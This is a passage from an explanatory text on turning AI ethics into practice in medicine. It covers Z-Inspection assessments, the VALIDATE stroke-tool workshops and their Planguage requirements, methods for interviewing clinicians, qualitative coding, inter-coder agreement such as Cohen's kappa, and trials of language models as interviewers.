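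Others have described the method's success more confidently. Helga Brogger, president of the Norwegian Society of Radiology, presented the exAID project as best practice (Brogger, in *Lessons Learned*). Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, cite Zicari and colleagues as having shown that co-creation makes AI systems more trustworthy, but the exAID study contains no measurement that could show this. Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on exAID, write in *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* that Z-Inspection increased stakeholders' trust in healthcare systems. They concede that there is little empirical evidence on how such assessments affect a system's long-term performance or public trust in clinical use.

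### Later cases

The initiative behind Z-Inspection has continued to develop the process. *How to Assess Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Zicari et al., 2022) gives practical recommendations for assessments throughout a system's life. *Auditing of AI* (2024) reports later applications beyond medicine, in environmental monitoring, and credits the process with giving experts from different backgrounds a structured way to reach agreement. In the exAID case, the experts could agree more easily on a list of issues than on what to do about overdiagnosis.

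The diabetes project of Beuthan and colleagues shows how the method has changed. It concerned XPRS, software from Seoul National University that shows which genes and variants raise or lower a patient's polygenic risk score, so that a doctor can discuss the score with the patient. The score combines the small effects of many genetic variants on a person's risk of disease. Three working groups examined the prototype in parallel, one for ethics, law and human rights, one for healthcare and one for technology. Each group described the problems in its own words before translating them into the terms of the EU guidelines.

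The translation involved judgement, because the ethics group found that most of its issues could fit in several places. For instance, it assigned informed consent to both privacy and stakeholder participation. It did not map the wider social debate about genetic screening, because that debate goes beyond the guidelines.

This project also included a human rights assessment using HUDERIA, a Council of Europe method. To save time, the group had an AI system draft sample answers to part of the questionnaire. Some were too general and all needed expert review, but they included points the group had missed in its own discussions. In its work on rights and ethics, the group considered whether people could refuse to learn their genetic risk, whether insurers might get the data, and how a risk score might affect a child.

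The medical group's main criticism, similar to the one made of exAID, was that the developers had built an explanation without specifying who would use it, at what point in a patient's care and for which decision. Correct details about genes could still be useless in a short consultation. XPRS also drew on Korean and Japanese data, so doctors could not assume that it worked equally well for people of other ancestry. The team concluded that the tool was not ready for clinical use, a clearer verdict than the exAID team's.

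Some weaknesses remained. The lists of working-group members include no patient representative, and the two researchers who had published XPRS sat in the medical group, so the assessment was not independent of the developers. Nobody had yet tested whether the explanations helped doctors or patients, although the team planned a user study. The technical group recommended that the software notify doctors, developers and authorities if its accuracy fell below a medically acceptable threshold, and that doctors then stop using it until the developers had restored it. The team did not say what the threshold should be.

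## How can workshops turn ethical concerns into measurable requirements?

Gaps like the missing accuracy threshold for XPRS are common. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022) reports that developers mostly omit requirements for responsible AI or state them as high-level project objectives, and it recommends making them measurable wherever sensible. In early 2023, staff of VALIDATE, an EU-funded project on a decision support system for acute stroke, tried to turn their own ethical concerns into measurable requirements in two two-hour workshops. The three people who ran the workshops co-wrote the published study (Lopez-Ramos and colleagues).

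### Twenty people in five teams

VALIDATE began in May 2022 with ten partners from Europe and Israel. Its software predicts how a patient will be doing three months after an ischaemic stroke, in which a blocked vessel cuts off blood to part of the brain. Doctors can dissolve the clot with drugs or remove it mechanically. Both treatments help on average, but some eligible patients do not improve or even get worse, and doctors struggle to predict which ones, according to the project's *VALIDATE D4.1 Study Initiation Package* (2025). The software's prediction could therefore affect whether a patient is treated, and the doctor has little time to question it.

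The organisers had expected 40 to 60 participants because the project seemed to employ about 70 people. Many of these were university administrators or had no part in the research, which left 32 eligible staff. Twenty of them took part, from eight institutions. They included neurologists, a radiologist, AI researchers, software developers, designers and patient representatives. The organisers mixed the professions in each team and limited teams to five members because they feared that someone in a larger group would contribute very little. They also tried to separate people from the same organisation, and asked everyone to join the video call from a room where nobody could overhear them.

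Even in a private room, junior staff may not speak freely when their boss is present. One team combined senior and junior staff from a single institution, and the lead facilitator noticed that the juniors were quieter than their leader. Some juniors did speak, since the article quotes four of the team's five members, but this was the only team to produce no more than fragments of a quantified requirement. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues suspect that the hierarchy was responsible, which is plausible but can't be established from a single team. They suggest that participants first think on their own and then speak in turn.

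### From stories to a ranked list

Before the first session, participants received a summary of the project, a description of the AI and definitions of the main terms. The facilitators then asked for stories. A story includes a patient, a decision and a consequence, and people can tell one without training in ethics, whereas a question like "What does transparency mean to you?" will probably draw general answers. The facilitators preferred real experiences but accepted hypothetical ones, as well as stories from outside stroke care. They kept their own opinions to themselves and avoided suggesting issues. A prompt about ethical problems in putting a system into use drew the most responses, 11, and another about technology that conflicts with a person's values drew nine.

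Some stories contained details that could hardly be anticipated in a general guideline. One participant recalled a prototype patient-tracking bracelet that its makers abandoned because it took too long to activate. Another pointed out that people from villages often reach the hospital later and with worse symptoms, so a model trained mostly on city patients may be inaccurate for them. A third would rather wake a senior colleague at night than rely on the software. Participants also mentioned that hospitals earn money from removing clots mechanically, which gives them a reason to favor a tool that recommends the procedure.

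Storytelling can miss concerns that no participant has a story about. One team had no clinician and ran short of relevant material, and the main facilitator rated the variety of contributions as low in several teams. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues propose that future workshops turn to a fixed list of principles after about 45 minutes of stories, to catch what nobody has mentioned.

Between the sessions, the facilitators coded the transcripts, which means that they labelled passages by topic. They distinguished issues, such as privacy, from dilemmas, in which pursuing one good thing costs another. They also labelled the context, so that a team could later see on a shared digital whiteboard where an issue had come from. Three dilemmas each came up four times:

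- whether to build one model for all patients or separate models for subgroups;
- whether to catch more true cases at the price of more false alarms;
- whether to give up some privacy for convenience.

In the second session, each team reviewed its list, voted on the most important issues, and drafted requirements for the winner.

### Sentences with blanks

The teams wrote their drafts in Planguage, short for "planning language", a notation that Tom Gilb described in 1989. A Planguage requirement is a sentence containing parameters, written in square brackets, that the project has to specify. It should also have a scale, which defines what to measure and in what unit, so that the team can record its progress.

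One of VALIDATE's examples reads: "All [development materials] are stored via [practices for privacy], with practice enabled before [date]." Suppose the materials are 60 files of patient data and model code, the practice is encryption, and the date is 30 June. If the team has encrypted 45 files by the end of May, it has completed 75% of the task. A checklist with a single box for secure storage wouldn't show this progress, because the box would stay empty until all 60 files were encrypted. The extra detail is useful only for tasks that can be partly complete, so Planguage isn't needed to track whether someone has submitted a form.

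### From an unused detector to a requirement

A participant in team 2 described a model that detects cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement and posture, in infants. The model found cases that doctors missed, but nobody could explain its results, so the people in charge did not use it. They wanted to prevent misuse and did not expect the model to pass medical device regulations. The participant agreed that there were reasons for caution but thought it unethical to leave children undiagnosed when a tool could have detected their condition.

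Team 2 drafted three requirements for explainability, the issue it later ranked first. The project would give explanations in lay language so that people could protect their own interests, keep those explanations within the project's constraints, and, where relevant, have a science communicator translate the information for stakeholders. The drafts include parameters in brackets but no scale, so nobody could use them to tell whether the work was, for example, 60% complete.

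The facilitators then refined the drafts for the project's ethics framework, the document that collects its ethical requirements. Its first explainability requirement is that a percentage of the tool's explainability methods are validated by a metric by a certain time. This resembles a draft from team 4, which had ranked validity first but also wrote about the share of explanation methods that clinicians had validated. The measurable version may therefore come more from team 4 than from the team that told the story.

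The article leaves the brackets empty. With invented values, the requirement might look like this:

| Part of the requirement | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Explainability methods | Five, including a list of the most influential factors and a highlighted area on the brain scan |
| Metric | Stroke doctors judge the explanation medically plausible in at least 45 of 50 test cases |
| Percentage | At least 80% of the methods, so four of the five |
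| Time point | Month 30 of the project |

If three of the five methods have passed by month 24, the team has reached 60% and has six months for a fourth to pass. The team can plan on that basis, and an outsider can check the result.

The figures can still mislead. The percentage counts all methods equally, so the team could reach 80% even if the one method that failed produced the only explanation doctors had time to read in an emergency. The choice of metric matters even more, because doctors may find an explanation plausible even though it misdescribes what the model did. Engineers could check for this by changing the factor that the explanation names and seeing whether the prediction changes. A method could satisfy the doctors and fail this test, or the reverse, so the group would have to decide which result it cares about.

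The same part of the framework requires the system to be "not a black box" by a certain time. A black box is a system whose inner workings people cannot follow. The requirement has a deadline but no agreed test, so one engineer could reasonably point to the list of influential factors and call the requirement met, while another could reasonably object that the calculations behind the list are as unreadable as before.

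The final wording also covers only one side of the participant's dilemma, that nobody could explain the model's diagnoses. It leaves out that nobody else could make them. A team with an accurate but opaque model could use the requirement to see that the model falls short, but not to decide how many patients would have to be missed without it to justify using it anyway. The framework would also need a requirement that protects accuracy, such as a limit on how many correct predictions the team may give up for a model that doctors can understand.

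Most of the published requirements are more like the black-box requirement than the percentage one. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues print 14 final requirements beside the teams' drafts, and only three contain a percentage or ratio, though nearly all include a space for a date. The workshops and later editing produced requirements far more specific than "be transparent", but a reviewer would still need judgement to decide whether the project had met many of them.

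### What the teams cared about

All five teams raised explainability, privacy, the validity of the model, and its robustness, meaning that it stays accurate in real hospitals and as the patient population changes. Explainability and epistemic authority received 16 mentions each. Epistemic authority is the degree to which clinicians trust the AI's recommendations and defer to them. Participants talked about doctors who overrule the software and then face questions of liability if the patient does badly, and about inexperienced doctors who never learn to judge for themselves because they feed everything into the tool. Fairness followed with 12 mentions, validity and transparency with 11 each, privacy with 9, and human autonomy and oversight with 8.

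These counts are small for five teams, and one talkative participant can raise them. They also differ from the teams' votes. Fairness had 12 mentions but often ranked fifth or lower. Most teams ranked validity and explainability near the top, while privacy and transparency each came first in one team and lower in the others.

| Team | Ranked first | Among its drafts | In the final framework |
|---|---|---|---|
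| 1 | Privacy | Store development materials according to privacy practices | The same, with a deadline |
| 2 | Explainability | Explain in lay language | A percentage of validated explanation methods, and "not a black box" |
| 3 | Transparency | Show doctors the tool's limitations in the app during emergencies | The same with a deadline, plus information for tracing results |
| 4 | Validity of the model | Show that patients do better when their doctors use the tool | A randomised trial with a minimum ratio of patients who improve |
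| 5 | Validity | Show that inexperienced doctors with the tool get results at least as good as stroke specialists | Spread over the sections on accuracy, human agency and unfair bias |

The vote had large consequences because each team quantified only its top issue out of about ten. No team ranked epistemic authority first, so none set out to write a requirement for it, although team 5's comparison of inexperienced doctors with specialists is related to it. If the same people had been grouped differently, the project might well have measured other issues. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not reach saturation, the point at which further sessions bring up nothing new.

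A draft requirement can also look more precise than it is. Team 4 wrote that X out of N patients whose doctors use the tool should have a "significantly improved" result compared with a control group. But statistical significance describes a difference between groups, not an individual patient's result. The requirement could instead compare the share of patients who live independently after 90 days, say 50% with the tool and 42% without it, and state how many patients the trial needs to distinguish that difference from chance. A mixed team with an hour or two to learn a new notation may miss this error, though a statistician would spot it quickly.

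### Are six of the issues really outside the EU guidelines?

Lopez-Ramos and colleagues also wanted to know whether workshops would raise issues missing from the EU guidelines. They list six that they could not map to the guidelines: prevention of harm to patients, validity, patient-inclusive care, quality of life, lawsuit prevention, and time sensitivity.

The claim is too strong for prevention of harm, one of the four principles from which the guidelines derive their seven requirements (*Implementing AI Ethics*, 2023). The researchers sorted the issues under those seven requirements, and none of them is called prevention of harm. But requiring robustness and safety makes little sense except as a way to protect people from harm. Team 3 also drafted a requirement for a thorough risk assessment, which it filed under transparency.

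Validity is also an unconvincing case. Participants used the word for data quality, model accuracy, benefit to patients, cost and several other things. Much of this belongs under robustness and safety, which includes accuracy, and the facilitators themselves divided team 5's validity drafts among sections on accuracy, human agency and unfair bias. But the guidelines do not spell out the medical standard of proof, a trial showing that patients fare better.

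Patient-inclusive care and quality of life are harder to classify. Some patients would accept a lower chance of recovery to avoid a treatment's side effects, and many cannot speak for themselves after a stroke. The guidelines' requirement of human agency covers part of this. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues argue that a general principle of autonomy doesn't fully capture how to represent a patient's voice in an AI recommendation. That is fair, but it shows that the guidelines lack detail here, not that they omit the issue. Lawsuit prevention differs because it mainly protects the hospital. It may conflict with the guidelines' requirement of accountability, which includes redress for people who are harmed. One participant, however, hoped that better evidence would lead to fairer outcomes in court.

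Time sensitivity is the workshop requirement most likely to be new. All five teams discussed it, and none of the seven requirements in the guidelines is about speed. In stroke care, a delay can cause the patient to lose brain tissue. Entering data and reading explanations both take time, so a team that improves explainability may make the tool worse in an emergency. The workshops added something to the guidelines here, but most of what they added was detail about stroke. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues find the guidelines broad enough to accommodate most of the workshops' requirements.

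No stroke patients were present to discuss quality of life, because the consortium had no direct access to them and bureaucratic obstacles over availability and payment kept the organisers from bringing them in. Members of a patient organisation spoke for them instead. The patient representative pressed for more patient involvement, which could have affected the measures as well as the list of issues. The framework uses the modified Rankin scale to measure success, a doctor's rating of disability that runs from no symptoms to death, and participants had already wondered whether this scale was adequate. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues recommend planning and funding patient involvement in the grant application.

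*Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* describes four co-creation workshops that brought people with Parkinson's disease together with health professionals, engineers and bioethicists. The discussions produced five themes, including human oversight and the psychological impact of AI. Including patients widened the discussion, but the themes would need much more work to become requirements that an engineer can test.

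### Hours and ratings

Each VALIDATE participant spent four hours in the sessions, and each facilitator spent 20. One person coded the transcripts, which took six hours per workshop. If all three facilitators attended throughout, the total was 170 hours: 80 for the participants, 60 for the facilitators and 30 for coding. Preparing the sessions and turning the drafts into a framework took more time, but the article gives no figure for this.

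Lopez-Ramos and colleagues think that one facilitator might be enough and that projects could skip the coding, which the team did for research purposes. These changes would reduce the total to about 100 hours. But the teams began their second session with the coded list, so someone would still have to draw up a list. Quantifying so few issues saved more time. If a team needs an hour to draft requirements for each issue, the nine issues it set aside would take nine more hours, and the participants' total would rise from 80 to 260 hours. Teams could divide the issues among themselves, but each requirement would then reflect the views of only three to five people.

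Participants liked telling stories better than writing requirements. They rated both sessions on a scale from 1 to 4, on which 2.5 is the midpoint:

| Average rating | After session 1 | After session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General feeling | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| Content and outcomes | 3.36 | 2.77 |
| Communication | 3.61 | 3.00 |
| Own technical and medical competence | 3.19 | 2.42 |

Every score fell, and participants' confidence in their own competence fell most, to just below the midpoint. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues conclude that Planguage was too complicated for such a mixed group in the time available. They recommend sending examples in advance or using facilitators who know the notation.

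A project could also choose an easier format, the ethical user story. In software development, a user story is a sentence or two about what someone needs from a product and why. Ethical user stories do the same for ethical needs, and developers add them to their ordinary task list. ECCOLA, a set of 21 cards in eight themes, provides prompts for writing them. A project on digital port terminals used these cards to plan passenger flow, and its researchers could turn 65% of their workshop notes into ethical user stories, according to *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021). The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) says the format makes requirements easy to trace but is hard to scale to larger projects. The format doesn't require a number, which is probably part of why people find it easier.

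Alternatively, specialists can do the drafting. In *Integrating participatory research and literature review*, patient representatives, clinicians and experts on ethics and law discussed their concerns in an online workshop. Requirements engineers and digital health experts then combined the results with a literature review and, after several rounds of comments, settled on 25 requirements. They translated some of these into software specifications. Agbese and colleagues have tried using ChatGPT to help draft and refine ethical requirements, with people overseeing the results. With either approach, the VALIDATE teams would not have had to struggle with the notation. But whoever picks the scale and the threshold also decides what counts as success, so participants would need a chance to object to the finished wording.

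### Were the requirements any good?

The ratings measure how people felt about the workshops. The facilitators also scored the quality of the outcomes, with medians of 3 or 4 out of 4 for every team, but they were judging requirements they had helped write. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues had planned two further checks, one of which, an assessment by experts, they postponed to an interview study in autumn 2024. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, lists a "Report of qualitative interview study" among VALIDATE's results, but the title alone does not confirm that this is the planned assessment.

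The other check was a comparison with Z-Inspection, which the project applied to the same tool. The researchers dropped the comparison because the results differed too much in scope and structure. It could have shown what a project loses by choosing the lighter method, but it would not have been fully independent, because all three workshop facilitators also co-wrote the Z-Inspection report, *Validation of a Trustworthy AI-based Clinical Decision Support System* (Bui, Madai and colleagues, 2023).

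Outsiders could now attempt the comparison because both datasets are public. *Supplementary materials for "Operationalizing AI Ethics in Medicine"* (2025) contains the workshop transcripts, whiteboards and questionnaire answers. *List of Ethical Requirements* (Hofvenschioeld, Hilbert and colleagues, 2026), released in February 2026, contains the requirements from the Z-Inspection and the dilemmas and risks behind them. A reader could at least check which concerns appear in only one dataset.

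### From the framework to the app

Some ethical requirements did influence the software. By October 2023, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project had assigned them to stages of AI development and, to comply with them, had built the tool to run offline on local laptops or hospital servers. The offline design fits team 1's concern for privacy, though the idea could equally have come from the Z-Inspection. IBM iX, the partner that designed the app, reports using the ethics framework during development. When the app went to the hospitals in January 2024, a year after the workshops began, the company still planned to turn the ethical requirements into development guidelines and software needs.

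The validity requirement has had less effect on the project's clinical study. Team 4 and the framework called for a randomised trial, in which chance decides whose doctors use the tool, to see whether patients do better with it. The project had submitted its study initiation package in October 2022, before the workshops, with a different design. Patients receive their usual treatment while a "shadow" researcher, who has no contact with the treating doctors, enters their data into the app. After three months, the researchers compare the prediction with what happened to the patient. This design is safe and can show whether the predictions are accurate, but not whether patients benefit, because no doctor acts on a prediction.

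The framework partly allows for this, since it also requires preparation for a randomised trial. In March 2026, two months before the planned end of the 48-month project, the Stroke Alliance for Europe's *Ensuring that artificial intelligence (AI) is safe and effective in stroke treatment* (2026) still described careful testing as a step to complete before the tools enter everyday care.

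## How are domain experts interviewed about an AI system, and how are the interviews analysed?

Researchers can interview experts one at a time to avoid the problem seen in one of the VALIDATE teams, where the junior staff were quieter than their leader. They can also follow up a single remark at length, but they miss the arguments between experts that made the melanoma workshops so productive. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, Samhammer, Roller and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 physicians who look after kidney transplant patients. The physicians had just tried an experimental decision support system that uses routine patient data to predict how likely a patient is to reject or lose the new kidney within 90 days. Another team could follow the same procedure with a different tool.

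### Whom to interview, and how many

In an expert interview, researchers ask what someone has learned from doing a job, including the unwritten rules of the workplace. They choose whom to invite by job, because the rest of the person's life matters little. Samhammer and colleagues included every senior physician at their institution who had experience with kidney transplants, was willing to take part and had not helped to plan or run the study. There were seven, so the researchers added seven junior physicians. Excluding colleagues involved in the study was sensible, because people seldom criticise their own project freely.

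A study of AI in general needs a wider mix of interviewees. In *Physicians’ Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Heinrichs, Kies and colleagues (2025) used maximum variation sampling, deliberately choosing 13 physicians who differed in age, specialty and length of experience. Other teams interview people who are easy to reach. For *Physicians’ Perspectives on AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Vijayakumar, Lee and colleagues (2023) invited 21 people to talk about CURATE.AI, a system that suggests drug doses. Two declined, six did not reply, and 12 gave interviews. All came from the researchers' own university or its hospital, and some had taken part in trials of the system. The interviewees were positive about it overall, but people with such close ties to a project would probably be positive about most versions of it.

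Volunteers may also like AI more than their colleagues do. In a survey that Heinrichs and colleagues ran before their interviews, physicians who knew AI tools well were more enthusiastic about them. If such people are also more likely to accept interview invitations, a team has to seek out sceptics, for instance by asking each interviewee to name a colleague who would refuse to use the tool.

Researchers often stop when they reach saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new. The VALIDATE workshops did not reach it. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study with American and Dutch physicians, the researchers coded interviews until they did. A team can check for saturation by tallying the new concerns from each interview. If interviews 11 to 14 add none, there is a case for stopping, but if the fourteenth adds three, the team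 should conduct a fifteenth. Samhammer and colleagues instead arrived at a sample of 14 by doubling the number of seniors available.

Saturation also depends on who is in the sample. A first interview with a nurse might raise a new problem even after ten more kidney specialists have added nothing. Samhammer and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that others also interview patients, developers and the rest of the clinical staff.

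### Trying the system first

The 14 physicians first estimated the risks of real patients without the system and then with its predictions. Because they had used the system, they could describe in the interviews afterwards what they had done when its predictions differed from their estimates, rather than guess what they would do.

Other researchers also had participants use the system before interviewing them. Bai and Finkelstein (2026), in *Multimodule Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration Pipeline for Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Analysis*, drew on three studies in which patients logged into a home rehabilitation system, filled in a survey and completed an exercise routine before anyone asked for their opinion. Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, interviewed only physicians who had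 used the AI system under study, which recommends antibiotics for sepsis, and regard this as a clear advantage over using vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary systems.

The test can also influence the answers. Samhammer and colleagues found that their physicians were interested in AI, but warn that the experiment may have influenced this attitude. A physician who sees three poor predictions in a row will judge the software more harshly than a colleague who sees none. A test at a desk, without a patient waiting, may also make the tool look easier to use than it is. Researchers can reduce these problems by asking a few general questions before the test and repeating them afterwards, and by recording which cases each person saw. They can then tell whether an opinion changed, and sometimes why.

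### Writing the guide

Most of these interviews are semi-structured. *SparkMe* (2026) defines this as following a prepared topic guide while adapting the questions to the answers. The guide makes the interviews comparable, and adapting the questions lets experts raise things the researchers had not thought of.

Samhammer and colleagues wanted to know how the physicians had experienced the test. They added questions on trust, transparency and responsibility because the literature on medical AI discusses these problems at length. They kept the questions open so that the physicians could raise other issues in their own words. Heinrichs and colleagues instead took their topics from the results of their survey and the comments respondents left at the end.

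A good order starts with what happened. The guide used by Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, moves from concrete experiences to feelings and only then to general reflections. Their interviewers also had to ask one question at a time, probe for detail, rephrase anything the person misunderstood, avoid leading questions, withhold judgement and accept a refusal to answer. An invented guide for the stroke tool could look like this:

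| Topic | Opening question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Tell me about a case in which the prediction surprised you. | What did you do next? |
| Trust | How did you decide whether to rely on a prediction? | When did you decide differently? |
| Transparency | What did you want to know about a prediction but couldn't find out? | What would you have done with that information? |
| Responsibility | Suppose you follow a prediction and the patient comes to harm. How would you see your part in it? | Who else would have a part? |
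| Anything else | What have I not asked about that matters in your work? | Can you give me an example? |

"Don't you agree that the doctor must stay responsible?" would be a bad interview question because it contains its own answer, which causes problems when the interview is analysed. Philipp Mayring, who developed qualitative content analysis, gives an example in *Qualitative Content Analysis With ChatGPT* (January 2025). An interviewer suggested to an unemployed teacher that trips to the job centre were stressful, and the teacher agreed but quickly turned to other worries. Mayring did not count the trips as a source of stress because the teacher had mentioned them only in response to the question.

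### A pretest in which half the answers missed the topic

An interview guide that looks complete can still fail. To find out how AI might affect physicians' autonomy, Grosser and colleagues built their guide on a 1986 model that divides autonomy into seven components: control over which patients to accept, over diagnosis and treatment, over the evaluation of care, over other professionals, over specialty and place of work, over earnings, and over the kind and amount of work. They tried the guide on seven hospital physicians in July and August 2024. The median interview lasted 21 minutes, which leaves about three minutes per component.

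The researchers found 22 subthemes, and half of them did not bear directly on autonomy. Seven of these concerned what AI can do, such as whether it could decide which patients to treat first. The other four concerned whether AI would influence the physicians' choice of employer or change their income. Three of the seven components of autonomy (accepting patients, choosing a specialty and place of work, and controlling one's earnings) had no subtheme.

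When asked about income, the physicians talked about whether they would earn more or less, but the researchers wanted to know whether AI would affect their control over their earnings. These differ because a physician could keep the same salary but lose the freedom to take on extra paid work. The physicians also switched between talking about the antibiotic system they had used and other systems they imagined. Grosser and colleagues recommend explaining each component, making clear that the interview is about autonomy, not the general benefits of AI, and stating which system a question refers to.

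They also raise the possibility that physicians do not regard earnings or choice of specialty as part of their autonomy. If so, clearer questions would produce clearer answers, but about a topic that matters only to the researchers.

The analysis may also have contributed to the gaps. Grosser and colleagues kept only subthemes that appeared in more than one interview, so they would have dropped anything that only one physician said about accepting patients. This rule makes sense in a study of common opinions, but in a pretest with seven people it hides some of what the guide can bring out.

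Researchers should also time the interview during a pretest. Guven and colleagues planned three parts for half-hour interviews but dropped the last one after three days because the human interviewers rarely reached it.

### From recording to categories

With the expert's consent, the interviewer records the conversation, and someone transcribes it word for word. Heinrichs and colleagues used transcription software and then checked the text. Checking is important because software that drops a "not" reverses an opinion. The team then removes names and other identifying details. This is difficult in a small department, where colleagues may recognise one of seven senior physicians from a single anecdote. Samhammer and colleagues interviewed in German, then translated and smoothed the passages they quoted. The two interviewers discussed these quotations to make sure they kept their original meaning.

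Qualitative content analysis is a rule-governed way to sort passages into categories and interpret them. Mayring has developed eight techniques for it. In deductive category assignment, the researcher takes the categories from theory before reading the text. In inductive category formation, the categories come from the text, and the researcher proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Write down the question that the analysis has to answer.
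2. Define what counts as a relevant passage, and how general the categories should be.
3. Set the units: the smallest piece of text that can receive a category, how much of the surrounding text a coder may use to understand it, and the body of text to which the categories apply.
4. Go through the text. Give each relevant passage an existing category, or create a new one.
5. After part of the material, revise the rules if necessary. Then fix them and apply them to everything.
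6. Group the categories under broader headings and interpret them.
7. Test whether a second coder, or the same coder at a later date, reaches the same result.

Mayring analysed the interview with the unemployed teacher to find which stresses of unemployment the teacher reported. He counted only changes that the teacher experienced as negative, and he wanted categories that could also fit other people. He ended up with six categories, including the loss of a beloved profession and financial uncertainty. The teacher also spoke of knowing one's own worth, but Mayring did not code this as wounded self-esteem because that would have gone further beyond the text than his rules allowed.

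Samhammer and colleagues analysed their interviews using both theory and categories drawn from the text. One researcher coded three interviews in Atlas.ti and turned the codes into a first scheme. A second researcher examined the scheme for these interviews, and the team discussed the results with other scientists. They then revised the scheme and applied it to the remaining 11 interviews. Two researchers went through the subcodes again, and the team made its final interpretation only after all the coding was done. They found nine themes in three groups: how physicians make decisions, what challenges they expect from AI, and how they experienced the test.

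An invented passage from a neurologist who has tried the stroke app illustrates the coding:

> "The app said his chances were poor, but I had just seen him lift his arm. I couldn't find out where the number came from, so I ignored it. Then his daughter asked what the computer thought, and I didn't know what to tell her. Our junior doctors love it, by the way. I'd want them to make up their own minds first."

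Suppose the question is what physicians need before they can use the predictions responsibly. A passage is included in the analysis if the physician asks for something or describes a difficulty caused by not having it. The categories should be general enough to apply to other patients and hospitals.

| Passage | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Poor chances, but the patient lifted his arm | Disputed | The physician disagrees with the app but does not say what is missing. |
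| Could not find out where the number came from | Reasons for the prediction | Without reasons, the physician ignored it. |
| Did not know what to tell the daughter | Help with explaining the prediction to families | The physician had no answer to give. |
| Junior doctors love it | None | This is an opinion about the app, not a need. |
| They should make up their own minds first | Own judgement before the prediction | The physician asks for a particular order of work. |

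One coder might put the first passage in a category for bedside findings that the app does not take into account, while another might leave it out as too speculative. If coders often disagree like this, the team has to tighten the category's definition.

Researchers who use thematic analysis have more freedom. In Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke's version, researchers get to know the data, create initial codes, look for themes, review them, define and name them, and write the report. A theme is a pattern of shared meaning and may span several topics. In the neurologist's answer, a researcher could find the theme "being left alone with a number", which links the missing reasons to the awkward moment with the daughter, two points that a table of needs would separate.

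In framework analysis, the team fills in a grid with a row for each interviewee and a column for each topic, and writes a short summary in each cell. The team can then read down a column to see what all the neurologists said about explanations, or along a row to see one person's views as a whole. Bai and Finkelstein note that such structured methods can make the work of mixed health research teams more consistent and easier to check. The grid and Mayring's rules are useful to a team that has to write requirements, because a developer can trace a category back to particular sentences. Thematic analysis may be better at explaining the experts' reasons for what they want.

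### How well do two coders agree?

Two coders can agree by chance, so the percentage of passages on which they agree is a poor test. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 passages fits the category "reasons for the prediction". Both apply the category to 30 passages, and neither applies it to 50. The first coder alone applies it to 12, and the second alone to 8. They agree on 80 passages, so observed agreement is 0.80.

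The first coder applied the category to 42 passages and the second to 38. If they had assigned it at random at those rates, the probability that both would apply it to a given passage would be 0.42 × 0.38, or about 0.16. The probability that both would leave it out would be 0.58 × 0.62, or about 0.36. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.52. With observed agreement of 0.80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58, which means the coders achieved about 58% of the agreement possible beyond chance.

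Whether 0.58 is good enough is a matter of convention. For Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

Kappa can also be low when the coders agree on almost everything. The right-hand column below shows an invented category that is rare.

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders apply it | 30 | 1 |
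| Only the first applies it | 12 | 3 |
| Only the second applies it | 8 | 4 |
| Neither applies it | 50 | 92 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Chance agreement | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.19 |

In one test in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), agreement was also 0.93 and kappa only 0.20, while a third measure, Gwet's AC1, was 0.97. The study attributes the low kappa to uneven categories and recommends reading the measures together. But in the invented example, the low kappa also reflects a real problem, because the coders agreed on only one of the eight passages that at least one of them marked. If those passages are the evidence for a requirement, agreement on the 92 that neither coder marked does little to show that the evidence is reliable.

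The coders also have to work independently, because someone who reviews finished work will tend to accept it. Hill, Dahil and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research*, had one researcher code a focus group and a second review the result, and calculated a kappa of 0.93. Two other analysts, who had not seen this coding, averaged only 0.34 against the panel's final agreed version. They had not helped to write the codes either, which may explain part of the difference.

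Some qualitative researchers reject agreement scores altogether. They regard coding as interpretation and see no reason why a nurse and a computer scientist, who bring different knowledge, should find the same thing. Requiring high agreement could push a team towards shallow categories, because coders can more easily agree that a physician mentioned families than on what the physician feared. Coders can also agree on a mistake. Grosser and colleagues calculated no score simply because they coded together and so had no separate judgements to compare.

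These objections are strongest when the aim is to understand a few people in depth. But if a team reports that 10 of 14 physicians wanted reasons for a prediction, readers need to know whether another coder would have counted ten or five. Samhammer and colleagues took a middle course. A second researcher checked the work, but they describe discussions rather than a score. Discussions are probably more useful while a coding scheme is still changing, because researchers can't tell from a score which definition to fix.

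### AI as interviewer and coder

Interviews take a lot of time, and several teams have tested whether language models can do part of the work. Guven and colleagues ran a randomised comparison with 41 university students, who were interviewed about seeking help with their studies. All the interviews were text chats that followed the same guide. An AI interviewed 20 of the students, and one of two people with some training in interviewing interviewed each of the other 21. All the students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a person.

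| Average per interview, unless stated otherwise | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Median duration | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Text from the student, in characters | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Length of an answer, in characters | 112 | 150 |
| How specific the answers were (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| How relevant the answers were (1 to 5) | 4.9 | 4.9 |
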